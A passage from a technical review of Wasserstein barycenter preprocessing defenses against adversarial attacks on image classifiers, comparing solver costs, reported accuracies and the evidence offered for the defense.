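This hardness does not affect images, because brightness moves over a two-dimensional grid, even though a classifier treats a CIFAR-10 image as a point in 3,072 dimensions. Most candidate positions also coincide on a grid. The mean of six pixel positions on a 32-by-32 grid can take only 187 values along each axis, so there are 34,969 distinct candidates instead of $1.2\times10^{18}$. If distance is measured horizontally and vertically, the best meeting point is a median in each coordinate, which can always be a pixel position. Restricting this kind of $W_1$ barycenter to the pixel grid therefore loses no accuracy.

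*Closing the Gap* (Wang and Xie, 2025) uses coordinatewise medians in the same way for general $W_1$ problems. Its main result is an algorithm for squared distance in any dimension. For any chosen $\alpha$ between 0 and 1, the algorithm finds a barycenter whose objective value is at most $1+\alpha$ times the minimum, in time polynomial in $(nN)^{1/\alpha}$ and the dimension. The best earlier guarantee was a factor of 2. A defense that uses a few copies on a fixed grid does not need this approximation.

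### Measured times for other solvers

In *A Unified Approach for Computing Wasserstein Barycenters of Discrete and Continuous Measures*, Xu, Zhu and Chen (2026) timed four solvers on ten images of the handwritten digit 3. The solvers were FRBary, their own method; WDHA, from *Optimal Transport Barycenter via Nonconvex-Concave Minimax Optimization* by Kim, Yao and colleagues (2025); debiased Sinkhorn, the entropic method of Janati and colleagues; and sGS-ADMM, an exact solver that works with full transport plans.

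| Solver | 100 × 100 | 200 × 200 | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Debiased Sinkhorn | 0.84 s | 6.73 s | 8 times |
| WDHA | 5.5 s | 67 s | 12 times |
| FRBary | 147 s | 423 s | 3 times |
| sGS-ADMM | 473 s | 16,470 s | 35 times |

The larger images have four times as many pixels, so the eightfold increase for debiased Sinkhorn matches the $n^{3/2}$ scaling of a kernel applied first to rows and then to columns. For sGS-ADMM, the time per iteration rose by a factor of about 20, close to the 16 that $n^2$ predicts, and the number of iterations nearly doubled. At 250 by 250, the sGS-ADMM implementation needed more than 300 gigabytes, almost exactly what ten full plans would take up at eight bytes per entry.

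An exact solution is practical at CIFAR-10 size. Xu and colleagues used linear programming to compute the exact barycenter of ten 28-by-28 digits, a problem with about 6.1 million transport variables. Six copies of a CIFAR-10 channel require 6.3 million variables, and the 7-by-7 window reduces that to about 300,000. Solving a few images exactly, with the defense's added terms included, would therefore be a good way to check how close the published iterations come to the optimum of their objective.

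Recent solvers have reduced both time and memory. Kim and colleagues' solver updates each dual potential in time proportional to $n\log n$ and uses memory proportional to $n$, compared with $n^3$ and $n^2$ for linear programming. *Sobolev Gradient Ascent for Optimal Transport* (2025) and FRBary also take $n\log n$ time per image and iteration, and Sobolev gradient ascent is guaranteed to converge to the global optimum. All three minimize squared distance, so using one of them in a defense would change the barycenter as well as the running time. *Newton Method for Fixed-Support Doubly Entropic Wasserstein Barycenter* (2026) instead speeds up the entropic problem on a fixed set of points.

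A neural network can also learn to predict barycenters. Lacombe and colleagues trained one on 100,000 pairs of outline drawings, and it produced the barycenter of two 512-by-512 images in 0.0092 seconds. GeomLoss, the fastest library they compared it with, took 1.41 seconds on the full images and 0.589 seconds when it skipped empty pixels. An exact solver took between 4 and 80 seconds on the same kind of drawing.

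This speed would be useful for a defense, but the network does poorly on the kinds of images a defense would give it. It badly distorted barycenters of five simple lines or ellipses that differed only in position and scale, and it did poorly on photographs of objects. Rotated and shifted copies of a photograph combine both difficulties. A learned solver would also give attackers a second network to target.

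### Training, inference and evaluation

The time needed to compute barycenters matters differently in training, in use and in testing. Subramanyam trains for a single epoch on barycenters of clean images, which requires one barycenter for each of CIFAR-10's 50,000 training images. Because these depend only on the images, they can be computed once, stored in about 150 megabytes at one byte per value, and reused for every network. Mirrored training images need almost no extra work, because mirroring an image swaps its two rotations, and the resulting barycenter is very nearly the mirror image of the original one. This single epoch follows much longer adversarial training.

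At inference, every query is a new image and needs its own barycenter. An evaluation requires far more barycenters if the attack includes the defense, because the barycenter must be recomputed each time an attack step changes the image.

Two published timings suggest that a barycenter of a CIFAR-10 image takes tens of milliseconds or less to compute. Subramanyam's *Sinkhorn Adversarial Attack and Defense* reports 3.2 minutes for a transport-based attack on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, using a Tesla V100 graphics processor. If this covers all 10,000 test images, the attack took about 0.02 seconds per image, for ten steps of ten Sinkhorn iterations each. Scaling down the debiased Sinkhorn time by $n^{3/2}$ gives about 0.05 seconds for 100 iterations on six copies of a color image. Neither timing is of a defense, so the table's 10 milliseconds per barycenter is an assumption.

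| Use | Barycenters | Time at 10 ms each |
|---|---|---|
| One epoch of training | 50,000 | 8 minutes |
| Testing 10,000 images attacked on the base classifier | 10,000 | 2 minutes |
| 20-step PGD through the full defense | 200,000 | 33 minutes |
| Square Attack through the full defense, 5,000 queries per image | up to 50 million | up to 6 days |

The PGD figure excludes the backward pass, which would add time and, if it runs through all 200 iterations, a lot of memory. Square Attack stops on an image once it succeeds, so 50 million is an upper limit. Testing 1,000 images instead of 10,000 would reduce the longest entry to about 14 hours, and running images in batches would shorten it further. These running times don't justify leaving the barycenter out of the attack.

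## Results with an ordinary classifier

Subramanyam and Raj tested their entropic barycenter on four image datasets: MNIST, CIFAR-10, Fashion-MNIST (small grayscale pictures of clothing) and CIFAR-100 (small color photographs in 100 classes). They used classifiers without adversarial training. They generated each attack against the base classifier without accounting for the barycenter, which the defense then computed from the attacked image.

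### The cost on clean images

The table gives accuracy on unattacked images, in percent, for the set of four copies (B4) and the set of six (B6).

| Collection | No defense | B4 | B6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 99.0 | 98.3 | 98.9 |
| Fashion-MNIST | 90.0 | 89.7 | 89.8 |
| CIFAR-10 | 94.8 | 90.5 | 88.4 |
| CIFAR-100 | 70.2 | 64.6 | 60.5 |

The defense barely raises the error rate on digits and clothing, probably because a classifier can recognize them from broad shapes that remain after a small rotation. The error rate rises more on color photographs, and on CIFAR-10, B6 more than doubles it, from 5.2 to 11.6 percent.

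### Accuracy after an attack

The next table shows percent accuracy on attacked images, without and then with the barycenter. The per-pixel budget was 0.1 on MNIST and Fashion-MNIST and 8/255 on the two CIFAR datasets. Attacks marked $L_2$ were instead limited to a perturbation with a Euclidean length of 1 on the grayscale images and 0.5 on the color ones. The paper gives no budget for AutoAttack and does not specify whether these results are for B4 or B6.

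| Attack | MNIST | Fashion-MNIST | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carlini-Wagner, $L_2$ | 63.19 → 96.07 | 14.14 → 80.44 | 0.06 → 83.07 | 0.01 → 55.31 |
| DeepFool, per-pixel | 42.52 → 94.69 | 42.59 → 81.05 | 1.81 → 78.11 | 0 → 54.46 |
| PGD, $L_2$ | 43.59 → 62.03 | 9.45 → 14.38 | 2.65 → 32.51 | not reported |
| PGD, per-pixel | 16.36 → 31.75 | 38.39 → 46.99 | 0 → 14.62 | not reported |
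| FGSM | 71.75 → 74.96 | 45.88 → 51.6 | 37.48 → 43.11 | not reported |
| AutoAttack | 9.13 → 28.12 | 0.6 → 2.75 | 0 → 10.15 | 0 → 4.54 |

Some attacks left many images correctly classified even without the defense, so the figures here are the share of lost accuracy that the barycenter restored. That share was between 78 and 92 percent against Carlini-Wagner and DeepFool on every collection, and between 2 and 33 percent against the other attacks.

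The per-pixel PGD result on Fashion-MNIST looks unreliable. PGD left 38 percent of images correctly classified, while AutoAttack, which includes two versions of PGD, left fewer than 1 percent. Either AutoAttack had a larger budget or PGD was badly tuned. If PGD was badly tuned, the 46.99 percent overstates what the barycenter achieved.

### Why minimal attacks are easy to undo

The two minimal attacks, DeepFool and basic Carlini-Wagner, stop just past the decision boundary, while PGD usually takes the image much further into the wrong class.

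A simple model shows how much this matters. Let $m$ be the margin by which the network prefers the correct label on the clean image, and suppose the perturbation lowers that margin by $km$. The label changes when $k$ exceeds 1. If the defense removes a fraction $r$ of the perturbation's effect and leaves the picture's own margin unchanged, the correct label returns when

$$(1-r)\,k<1,\qquad\text{or}\qquad r>1-\frac1k.$$

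With DeepFool's 2 percent overshoot, $k$ is about 1.02, so the defense only has to remove 2 percent of the effect. At $k=5$, it has to remove 80 percent.

Xu, Evans and Qi (2017) report in *Feature Squeezing* that DeepFool's perturbations had an average Euclidean length of 0.235 on their CIFAR-10 network, which can be used to estimate $k$. A perturbation of 8/255 at every pixel value has a length of 1.74, more than seven times as long. If the effect of a perturbation grows in proportion to its length, the model gives the following thresholds.

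| Perturbation on CIFAR-10 | Euclidean length | Share of the effect to remove | Lost accuracy restored by the barycenter |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepFool | 0.235 | 2% | 82% |
| PGD, $L_2$ | up to 0.5 | up to 53% | 32% |
| PGD, per-pixel | up to 1.74 | up to 86% | 15% |

The thresholds are rough because the lengths and the restored accuracy come from different networks, and the 2022 experiments used a per-pixel version of DeepFool. On CIFAR-10 and MNIST, the attacks fall in the order the model predicts. On Fashion-MNIST, the two kinds of PGD are reversed, but that comparison includes the suspect result.

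The Carlini-Wagner attack allows a direct test because its margin parameter $\kappa$ sets how strongly the network must prefer the wrong label before the attack stops. At $\kappa=0$, the image only has to cross the decision boundary. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected* (2017) examined a 3-by-3 mean filter, which replaces each pixel with the average of its neighborhood, and reports that it reversed 80 percent of the low-confidence examples, but that examples with about three times the distortion survived it. Subramanyam and Raj do not report their $\kappa$, but the high recovery suggests that it was zero or close to it.

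*Mitigating Adversarial Effects Through Randomization* (2017) offers another explanation for similar results: attacks that take many steps overfit to one network and stop working when anything changes. This may be part of the answer. *Adversarial examples in the physical world* (2016) found that examples from the one-step FGSM survived blur, noise and JPEG compression better than those from iterative attacks. At equal budgets, the barycenter defense also restored more accuracy against PGD than against FGSM on all three collections tested with both attacks, but only by 4 to 7 percentage points. DeepFool also takes many steps, and the gap between DeepFool and PGD is more than 60 points, so the stopping point seems to matter much more than overfitting.

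Mild disturbances may be especially ineffective against PGD. In *CLIP is Strong Enough to Fight Back*, Xing, Zhao and Sebe (2025) added random noise to images given to CLIP, a model that matches images with text. Noise of up to 4/255 moved CLIP's internal representation of a PGD-attacked image less than that of a clean image. Only stronger noise substantially shifted the representations of attacked images. In *Beyond False Stability*, Malik, Naseer and Khan (2026) found that noise as strong as the attack, 4/255, gave CLIP no effective robustness, while noise of 48/255 recovered substantial accuracy. The shift in CLIP's representation followed the same pattern under strong geometric transformations. If ordinary classifiers behave similarly, rotations of 2 or 3 degrees may be too small to undo PGD. Larger rotations might work better but also lower the classifier's accuracy.

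### Simple transformations give similar results

Minimal attacks also fail against transformations that involve no optimal transport. *Assessing Threat of Adversarial Examples on Deep Neural Networks* (Graese, Rozsa and Boult, 2016) used 10,000 MNIST examples from FGSM, but increased the perturbation only until the label changed, which made FGSM a minimal attack along a fixed direction. Without the transformations below, the network classified none of the attacked images correctly.

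| Transformation | Accuracy on attacked digits |
|---|---|
| Random noise | 28% |
| Blur of about one pixel | 59% |
| Shift by one pixel | 65% |
| Crop by one pixel and resize | 78% |
| Summed predictions for five crops | 91% |

In the 2022 experiments, FGSM on MNIST used a fixed budget of 0.1, and the barycenter raised accuracy by only three percentage points. The networks differ, but the contrast again suggests that the barycenter's benefit depends on where the attack stops.

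*Mitigating Adversarial Effects Through Randomization* reports an ImageNet experiment with even smaller movements. An image could take four positions inside a frame one pixel wider and taller. The attacker optimized against three of them, and the defense used the fourth. For one network, accuracy rose from 0.9 to 97.2 percent against DeepFool and from 0.8 to 70.2 percent against Carlini-Wagner, but only from 36.4 to 39.6 percent against FGSM at the smallest budget tested. Moving the image by one pixel therefore helped mostly against the same attacks as the barycenter did.

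The evidence for rotation alone is weaker. Dang and Matsui (2019), in *Image Transformation can make Neural Networks more robust against Adversarial Examples*, restored the labels of attacked MNIST digits by rotating them, but they used only 20 digits and picked the best angle for each one. A real defender could not pick angles this way without knowing the correct label. The angles they list for ten of the digits range from 10 to 38 degrees, far more than a barycenter defense uses.

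The evidence on blurring is much closer to the barycenter experiments. Li and Li (2016) had already reported in *Adversarial Examples Detection in Deep Networks with Convolutional Filter Statistics* that a small averaging filter recovers many attacked images. Xu, Evans and Qi tested a median filter, which replaces each pixel with the median of a 2-by-2 block, against attackers who did not know about it. The table compares their CIFAR-10 results with the barycenter's.

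| Test on CIFAR-10 | Barycenter | 2-by-2 median filter |
|---|---|---|
| Clean images | 94.8 → 90.5 (B4) or 88.4 (B6) | 94.8 → 89.3 |
| Carlini-Wagner, $L_2$ | 0.06 → 83.07 | 0 → 83 or 87, depending on the target label |
| DeepFool | 1.81 → 78.11 | 2 → 83 |
| FGSM | 37.48 → 43.11 at 8/255 | 15 → 38 at about 4/255 |
| Iterative attack using its full budget | 0 → 14.62 at 8/255 | 8 → 56 at about 2/255 |

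The last two rows use different budgets, so they do not show which method is better. The first three are more comparable, and in them the filter does about as well as the barycenter and loses about as much clean accuracy. The networks still differ, though, and Xu and colleagues attacked only 100 images, all of which the network had already classified correctly. With so few images, an accuracy of 83 percent has a standard error of about 4 points.

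In a larger test with 1,000 images, the same filter raised CIFAR-10 accuracy against untargeted Carlini-Wagner attacks from 0 to 68 percent, compared with 73 percent on filtered clean images. *Feature Squeezing Mitigates and Detects Carlini/Wagner Adversarial Examples* (Xu, Evans and Qi, 2017) attributes this success partly to the attack being designed to change the input as little as possible.

### A conflict between the tables

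Subramanyam and Raj also report results for an unnamed per-pixel attack with a budget of 0.17, and these look much better than the PGD results. Without the defense, the attack reduced accuracy to 0.5 percent on MNIST and to zero on the other datasets.

| Collection | B6, unnamed attack at 0.17 | B4, unnamed attack at 0.17 | Barycenter, PGD at a smaller budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 90.3 | 85.9 | 31.75 at 0.1 |
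| Fashion-MNIST | 67.7 | 66.9 | 46.99 at 0.1 |
| CIFAR-10 | 53.8 | 55.7 | 14.62 at 8/255 |
| CIFAR-100 | 21.2 | 22.3 | not reported |

On CIFAR-10, accuracy is almost four times as high with a budget of 0.17 as with 8/255, although 0.17 is more than five times as large. The paper does not explain this, and it describes accuracy as low when the budget rises to 16/255, which is still much less than 0.17.

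A difference in units could explain part of the discrepancy. Networks often receive pixel values divided by their standard deviation, roughly 0.2 to 0.25 on CIFAR-10. If the 0.17 refers to these rescaled values, the true budget was between 9/255 and 11/255. That would still be slightly larger than the PGD budget, so it can't explain the higher accuracy. An attack that stopped soon after the label changed would explain it better, since it could reduce the base classifier's accuracy to zero and still leave images easy to repair. This is a guess that the released code might confirm. Until then, the results for named attacks are better evidence, and the 53.8 and 55.7 percent figures should not count as evidence of robustness to strong per-pixel attacks.

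### What the heatmaps add

Subramanyam and Raj also use Grad-CAM, which highlights the parts of an image that contribute most to a network's score for a class. They show heatmaps for clean images, attacked images and barycenters from three of the collections. The barycenters' heatmaps resemble the clean images' heatmaps more closely than the attacked images' heatmaps do. Subramanyam and Raj conclude that barycenters keep the traits of the original image and are therefore more likely to receive the correct label.

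The paper shows only a few example heatmaps, gives no numerical measure of their similarity, and does not say how they were chosen or which class they are for. If they are for the predicted class, an attacked image has a different heatmap partly because its predicted class is different, and a successful repair brings back the original class along with its heatmap. The heatmaps would then mostly repeat the accuracy figures. Heatmaps for the correct class, compared across the whole test set, would be more informative. Even those could not show that transport was responsible, because a blurred or slightly rotated image also keeps the traits of the original.

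### Missing controls and the gap to adversarial training

The 2022 experiments don't include a single rotated copy, the pixel mean or a mild blur as controls, so they can't isolate the effect of transport. Work by others suggests that moving the image slightly or blurring it would do well against minimal attacks, but none of that work uses the same networks and attacked images. The pixel mean is the most informative control because it uses the same copies and omits only the transport. Anyone could add it to the code that Subramanyam and Raj released.

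It would also be useful to vary how far the attacked images lie beyond the boundary. Guo and colleagues did this by multiplying finished Carlini-Wagner perturbations by a factor of 1 or more. The same test here would show how quickly the barycenter's 83 percent accuracy falls as the perturbation grows. If accuracy stayed high at several times the original perturbation length, the explanation based on minimal attacks would be wrong.

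Subramanyam and Raj acknowledge that methods with adversarial training achieve higher accuracy, and that sound robustness to AutoAttack is hard to achieve without it. They present the barycenter as a new direction for defenses that need no training. The accuracy gap is large even though the attacks were not designed to counter the barycenter. On CIFAR-10, the defense reached 14.62 percent against per-pixel PGD, while the adversarially trained network of Mądry and colleagues reached 64 percent against transferred attacks.

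## Combining barycenters with adversarial training

Subramanyam's 2023 method combines barycenters with adversarial training. It takes an adversarially trained network, briefly adapts it to barycenters, and keeps the barycenter as a preprocessing step.

### One epoch on clean barycenters

The procedure has four steps.

1. Take a published checkpoint, meaning the saved weights of an adversarially trained network.
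2. Compute the Beckman barycenter $b(x_i)$ of every clean training image $x_i$.
3. Train for one epoch on these barycenters with the original labels, minimizing the ordinary loss $\frac1n\sum_i L(\theta,b(x_i),y_i)$. The optimizer is stochastic gradient descent with a learning rate of 0.0001, momentum of 0.9 and no weight decay.
4. At test time, compute the barycenter of every incoming image and classify that.

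Step 3 trains the network to classify barycenters, which differ slightly from the photographs it learned from. This step uses no attacked images, so any robustness in the network's weights must come from the checkpoint. Subramanyam expects clean training to improve clean accuracy but harm robust accuracy, and gives this as the reason for starting from a robust network.

This also explains why the training is so short. Subramanyam reports that with more epochs, clean accuracy keeps rising while robust accuracy falls back to the checkpoint's level and then below it. The paper gives no figures for these longer runs.

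A short calculation shows why the first epoch can be nearly free. Suppose the checkpoint exactly minimizes the adversarial loss $R$, and let $g$ be the gradient of the clean loss there. A step of size $\eta$ against $g$ changes the two losses by approximately

$$\Delta_{\text{clean}}=-\eta\|g\|^2,\qquad \Delta R=\tfrac12\eta^2\,g^\top Hg,$$

where $H$ is the matrix of second derivatives of $R$. The clean loss falls in proportion to the step, while the adversarial loss rises only with its square. Small steps therefore gain clean accuracy at little cost, and the cost catches up as the weights move further away. Real checkpoints only approximate a minimum, so this is a guide to the pattern and not a prediction of the numbers.

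*On the Robustness Tradeoff in Fine-Tuning* (2025) reports a similar decline in a different setting, where pretrained networks learn a new task. On Caltech256, a collection of object photographs, robust accuracy rose to about 25 percent by step 400 and then fell to about 10 percent, although clean accuracy had improved. The early rise probably reflects the networks learning the new categories. The later fall shows how much robustness continued training can remove.

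### Results on CIFAR-10

The checkpoints come from several variants of adversarial training. TRADES penalizes differences between a network's predictions for clean and attacked images. AWP perturbs the network's weights as well as the images during training. LBGAT pulls the robust network's outputs toward those of a network trained on clean images, and RST adds unlabeled photographs to the training data. *LAS-AT* (2022) uses a second network to choose the settings of the training attack, such as its budget and number of steps. LAS-TRADES and LAS-AWP combine this approach with TRADES and AWP.

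Every attack could change each pixel by at most 8/255, and the attacker did not account for the barycenter. The table gives percent accuracy for the checkpoint and then for the full defense. PGD-20 is PGD with 20 steps, and CW is the Carlini-Wagner attack.

| Checkpoint | Clean | PGD-20 | CW | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TRADES-AWP | 85.36 → 87.32 | 59.25 → 62.32 | 57.07 → 75.85 | 56.17 → 65.32 |
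| LBGAT | 88.22 → 88.38 | 54.60 → 58.43 | 54.29 → 74.61 | 52.23 → 61.22 |
| LAS-AT | 86.23 → 86.21 | 56.41 → 60.64 | 55.54 → 74.09 | 53.58 → 63.59 |
| LAS-TRADES | 85.24 → 86.15 | 57.07 → 60.03 | 55.45 → 73.75 | 54.15 → 63.43 |
| LAS-AWP | 87.74 → 87.45 | 60.16 → 61.16 | 58.22 → 74.81 | 55.52 → 63.23 |
| RST | 89.69 → 90.68 | 62.51 → 64.38 | 61.06 → 77.08 | 59.71 → 66.20 |

The gain depends mostly on the attack. It is 16 to 20 points against CW, 6 to 10 against AutoAttack and only 1 to 4 against PGD-20. AutoAttack is normally a harder test than PGD-20, but all six defended networks score higher against it. This is probably because AutoAttack stops working on an image once the predicted label has changed. The PGD-20 column is therefore the safer guide to what the defense adds.

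By that measure, the barycenter works no better here than it did with an ordinary classifier. It restores between 4 and 14 percent of the accuracy that PGD-20 removed, compared with 15 percent for per-pixel PGD in the 2022 CIFAR-10 experiments. The checkpoint alone accounts for most of the robust accuracy in the table.

The smallest PGD gains are also uncertain, because an accuracy near 60 percent on 10,000 test images has a standard error of about half a point, and Subramanyam reports no repeated runs. The defended LAS-AWP network's accuracy falls by 2.5 points when PGD goes from 10 steps to 20, while the other five networks lose less than one point, so one of the two LAS-AWP figures may contain a wrong digit.

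The largest PGD gain comes from a separate test with FAT, a method that trains on milder attacks. Accuracy against PGD-20 rose from 46.13 to 57.02 percent, but clean accuracy fell from 89.34 to 84.59 percent. Subramanyam suggests that clean accuracy fell because the extra epoch does not follow FAT's training curriculum.

### CIFAR-100, Tiny ImageNet and larger networks

Subramanyam gives no AutoAttack results for the main CIFAR-100 comparison.

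| Checkpoint, CIFAR-100 | Clean | PGD-20 | CW |
|---|---|---|---|
| TRADES-AWP | 60.17 → 63.67 | 33.60 → 36.15 | 57.07 → 51.92 |
| LBGAT | 60.64 → 66.04 | 34.53 → 36.01 | 30.65 → 52.92 |
| LAS-AT | 61.80 → 62.45 | 32.83 → 36.17 | 31.12 → 49.60 |
| LAS-TRADES | 60.62 → 62.58 | 32.51 → 34.96 | 29.51 → 50.99 |
| LAS-AWP | 64.89 → 65.50 | 36.36 → 37.27 | 33.92 → 52.27 |

The CW baseline of 57.07 for TRADES-AWP is almost certainly a copying error. It is identical to the method's CIFAR-10 figure and 23 points higher than the network's own PGD-20 accuracy. *LAS-AT* lists 31.12 percent for AWP on CIFAR-100, though that network has slightly different clean accuracy and may not be the same checkpoint. With a baseline near 31, the apparent loss of 5 points would be a gain of about 21, in line with the other rows.

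On Tiny ImageNet, the pattern across attacks is the same.

| Checkpoint, Tiny ImageNet | Clean | PGD-50 | CW | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LAS-AT | 44.86 → 45.12 | 22.16 → 24.54 | 18.54 → 37.14 | 16.74 → 27.78 |
| LAS-TRADES | 41.38 → 43.07 | 18.36 → 19.25 | 14.50 → 35.13 | 14.08 → 25.59 |
| LAS-AWP | 45.26 → 46.91 | 23.42 → 24.70 | 19.88 → 37.93 | 18.42 → 27.00 |

The LAS-TRADES network has the largest AutoAttack gain in the paper, 11.51 points, but it gains less than one point against PGD with 50 steps.

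Subramanyam also tests two larger networks and concludes that deeper and wider models benefit more. That holds for clean accuracy, which rose from 85.66 to 88.87 percent on CIFAR-10 with a 70-layer LAS-AWP network. But against AutoAttack, the defense raised that network's accuracy by 4.93 points, to 62.54 percent, and the 34-layer version's by 7.71 points, to 63.23 percent.

The second network is a wider LBGAT model for CIFAR-100, whose AutoAttack accuracy rose from 31.92 to 40.26 percent. This baseline also appears to be wrong, because *LAS-AT* gives 30.20 percent for LBGAT and lists 31.92 on the next line, for LAS-AWP. With a baseline of 30.20, the gain would be about 10 points instead of the reported 8.34.

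### The comparison with purification methods

Subramanyam compares the defense with two purification methods, which optimize each input at test time before classifying it. With RST, the barycenter defense reached 66.20 percent accuracy against AutoAttack, compared with 63.10 percent for Hedge on an RST network and 60.67 percent for the method labeled TRADES-SSL.

Neither method is a demanding benchmark. Croce, Gowal and colleagues (2022), in *Evaluating the Adversarial Robustness of Adaptive Test-time Defenses*, retested nine defenses of this kind on CIFAR-10 with attacks designed for each. The table shows their results for these two methods, on base networks that may differ from those in Subramanyam's comparison.

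| Method | Accuracy reported by its authors | Accuracy in the retest | Same network without the method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hedge | 65.70 | 61.0 | 63.0 |
| Self-supervised purification (SSL) | 63.83 | 58.4 | 59.4 |

Both methods made their networks slightly less robust and multiplied inference time by 46 and 407. Like them, the Beckman defense solves an optimization problem for every input. It beat their published results, but both methods later lost their advantage, so this is weak evidence that the Beckman defense will keep its advantage.

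### The missing ablation

The full defense changes both the network's weights and its input. Separating their effects requires four measurements, but Subramanyam reports only two.

| Weights | Original image as input | Barycenter as input |
|---|---|---|
| Published checkpoint | reported | missing |
| After the extra epoch | missing | reported |

The upper right cell would show the effect of preprocessing alone, and measuring it requires no training. The lower left cell would show the effect of the extra epoch alone. Repeating that epoch with pixel means instead of barycenters would then test whether optimal transport matters.

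The closest published evidence on the lower left cell suggests that barycenters contribute little to the gains in clean accuracy. In *Improving Generalization of Adversarial Training via Robust Critical Fine-Tuning*, Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned adversarially trained networks on clean images. When they updated all layers of an 18-layer network for CIFAR-10, clean accuracy rose from 81.46 to 83.56 percent and accuracy against 10-step PGD fell from 53.63 to 52.66 percent.

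Their own method, RiFT, avoids that loss. It trains only the layer whose weights matter least for robustness, then blends the old and new weights. On the 34-layer architecture that Subramanyam also uses, RiFT left PGD accuracy within 0.02 points of its starting value, so its gains in clean accuracy are a useful comparison.

| Average clean gain, 34-layer network | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|
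| Beckman defense, five checkpoints | 0.5 points | 2.4 points |
| RiFT, one checkpoint, no barycenters | 0.5 points | 2.2 points |

The close match may be partly luck, because RiFT trains for ten epochs and its learning rate, summed over those epochs, is about 55 times that of Subramanyam's single epoch. But RiFT's results show that clean training alone can produce gains of this size, including the larger gain on CIFAR-100.

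Clean training tends to lower PGD accuracy, so the PGD gains need a different explanation, and preprocessing is the natural candidate. Another possibility is that the attacks targeted the published checkpoint, whose weights differ from those of the defended network. Some perturbations may then have failed simply because of that difference, but Subramanyam does not specify which weights the attacker used.

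### What the mutual-information figures measure

Subramanyam proposes that mutual information, the amount that knowing one quantity reveals about another, explains why the defense works. The first version uses the mutual information between a network's weights and its prediction for an image, and Subramanyam takes a high value as a sign of good performance.

The source that Subramanyam cites for this measure, Smith and Gal's *Understanding Measures of Uncertainty for Adversarial Example Detection* (2018), supports the opposite reading. Smith and Gal treat the network's weights as uncertain and sample many plausible versions of the network. Mutual information is high when these versions disagree about an image, which means the training data don't determine how to classify it. Smith and Gal treat high mutual information as a sign that the image may be adversarial.

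They also show that a simpler quantity approximates it up to a constant factor:

$$\frac1C\sum_{j=1}^{C}\frac1T\sum_{i=1}^{T}(p_{ij}-\hat p_j)^2.$$

Here $p_{ij}$ is the probability that sampled network $i$ assigns to class $j$, and $\hat p_j$ is the average over the $T$ sampled networks. Subramanyam uses this formula without describing any sampling of weights. If $i$ instead runs over test images, the formula measures how much predictions vary from one image to the next. With ten classes, it is zero when every prediction is the same and 0.09 when every prediction is fully confident and each class is predicted equally often. The formula doesn't use the correct labels, so a network that is confidently wrong can also score 0.09.

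Subramanyam's own results show that the measure does not track accuracy from one network to another.

| CIFAR-10 network | Measure, clean test images | Clean accuracy | Measure, CW attack | Accuracy, CW attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LAS-AT | 0.026 | 86.23 | 0.019 | 55.54 |
| LAS-AT with barycenters | 0.029 | 86.21 | 0.022 | 74.09 |
| LAS-TRADES | 0.040 | 85.24 | 0.032 | 55.45 |
| LAS-TRADES with barycenters | 0.045 | 86.15 | 0.036 | 73.75 |

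Under the CW attack, undefended LAS-TRADES scores higher on this measure than defended LAS-AT but is almost 19 points less accurate. Adding the defense to either network raises the measure, but more confident predictions would produce that rise, and an epoch of clean training could well make predictions more confident.

A second version measures how much a network's predictions for clean images reveal about its predictions for the attacked versions. For LAS-AT under FGSM, it rises from 0.218 to 0.275 when barycenters replace both sets of images. This version is closer to what a defense should achieve, because a successful repair makes the two sets of predictions agree. But it also depends on how confident the network is. Suppose there are two equally common classes and a network labels every image correctly, clean or attacked. If it gives the correct class a probability of 60 percent each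 time, the mutual information is 0.0008. At 95 percent it is 0.38, even though the labels are the same. Agreement between predicted labels would be a simpler and more informative measure.

### Clusters in a t-SNE plot

Subramanyam uses t-SNE, a method that arranges data points in a plane so that close neighbors stay close, to plot the internal features that a network computes for handwritten zeros and ones. The two digits form separate clusters for clean images, overlap after an attack, and separate again when barycenters replace the attacked images. Subramanyam concludes that the barycenter "nullifies the effect of adversarial noise".

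Distances in t-SNE plots can mislead. *t-SNE Exaggerates Clusters, Provably* (Bergam, Snoeck and Verma, 2025) shows that adding the same constant to all squared distances between points leaves the t-SNE result unchanged, so any dataset with well-separated clusters has a counterpart with almost no separation that gives the same plot. This construction generally needs many dimensions, however, and Subramanyam's network has only two features before its classification layer, so the result does not show that these particular clusters are false. An ordinary scatter plot of the two features would avoid the issue and could also include the decision boundary.

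The boundary matters because two clusters can be well separated while one or both lie on the wrong side of it. The network also limits the evidence, because Subramanyam deliberately used a weak MNIST model with 51 percent accuracy so that two features would be enough to show the effect. The plots are consistent with the barycenter undoing some of the attack on two easily distinguished digits, but they can't show how much noise it removes from a CIFAR-10 photograph.

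### The appeal to distributionally robust optimization

Subramanyam describes the extra epoch as a case of distributionally robust optimization (DRO). This approach protects a model against uncertainty about the data it will meet, by minimizing the worst average loss over a whole set $\mathcal Q$ of possible data distributions:

$$\min_\theta\;\sup_{Q\in\mathcal Q}\;\mathbb E_{(x,y)\sim Q}\,L(\theta,x,y).$$

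Adversarial training fits this form. If $\mathcal Q$ contains every distribution that an attacker can produce by moving each image within the budget, the worst case is an attack on every image. Subramanyam argues that barycenters are samples from a distribution in $\mathcal Q$, so training on them also counts as DRO.

But the extra epoch averages the loss over one fixed distribution, the barycenters of the training images, so it has no inner maximization. When $\mathcal Q$ contains only one distribution, the formula reduces to ordinary training. Low loss on one distribution in a larger set is weak evidence of low loss on the worst one, as two made-up networks show.

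| | Average loss on barycenters | Average loss on the worst distribution in the set |
|---|---|---|
| Network A | 0.2 | 3.0 |
| Network B | 0.4 | 1.0 |

Training on barycenters selects network A, while DRO selects network B. DRO's worst-case distribution also depends on the network, so it must be recomputed as the weights change, whereas Subramanyam's barycenters stay fixed throughout training.

Subramanyam states that a barycenter differs from its image by more than the attacker's budget, so an attacker limited to 8/255 could not produce it from that image. A larger set of allowed images could include the barycenters, but training on them would still not search that set for the worst-case image.

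*Wasserstein Distributional Adversarial Training for Deep Neural Networks* (Bai, He and colleagues, 2025) uses DRO to fine-tune networks. The attacker is limited by the average perturbation across the dataset, so it can change some images more than others. For every batch, the method computes a new attack of this kind on the current network and then updates the weights. In the best run for a TRADES network, at most 20 epochs of fine-tuning raised accuracy against the distributional attack from 42.99 to 50.53 percent, and accuracy against an attack with the usual per-image limit from 57.05 to 59.99 percent.

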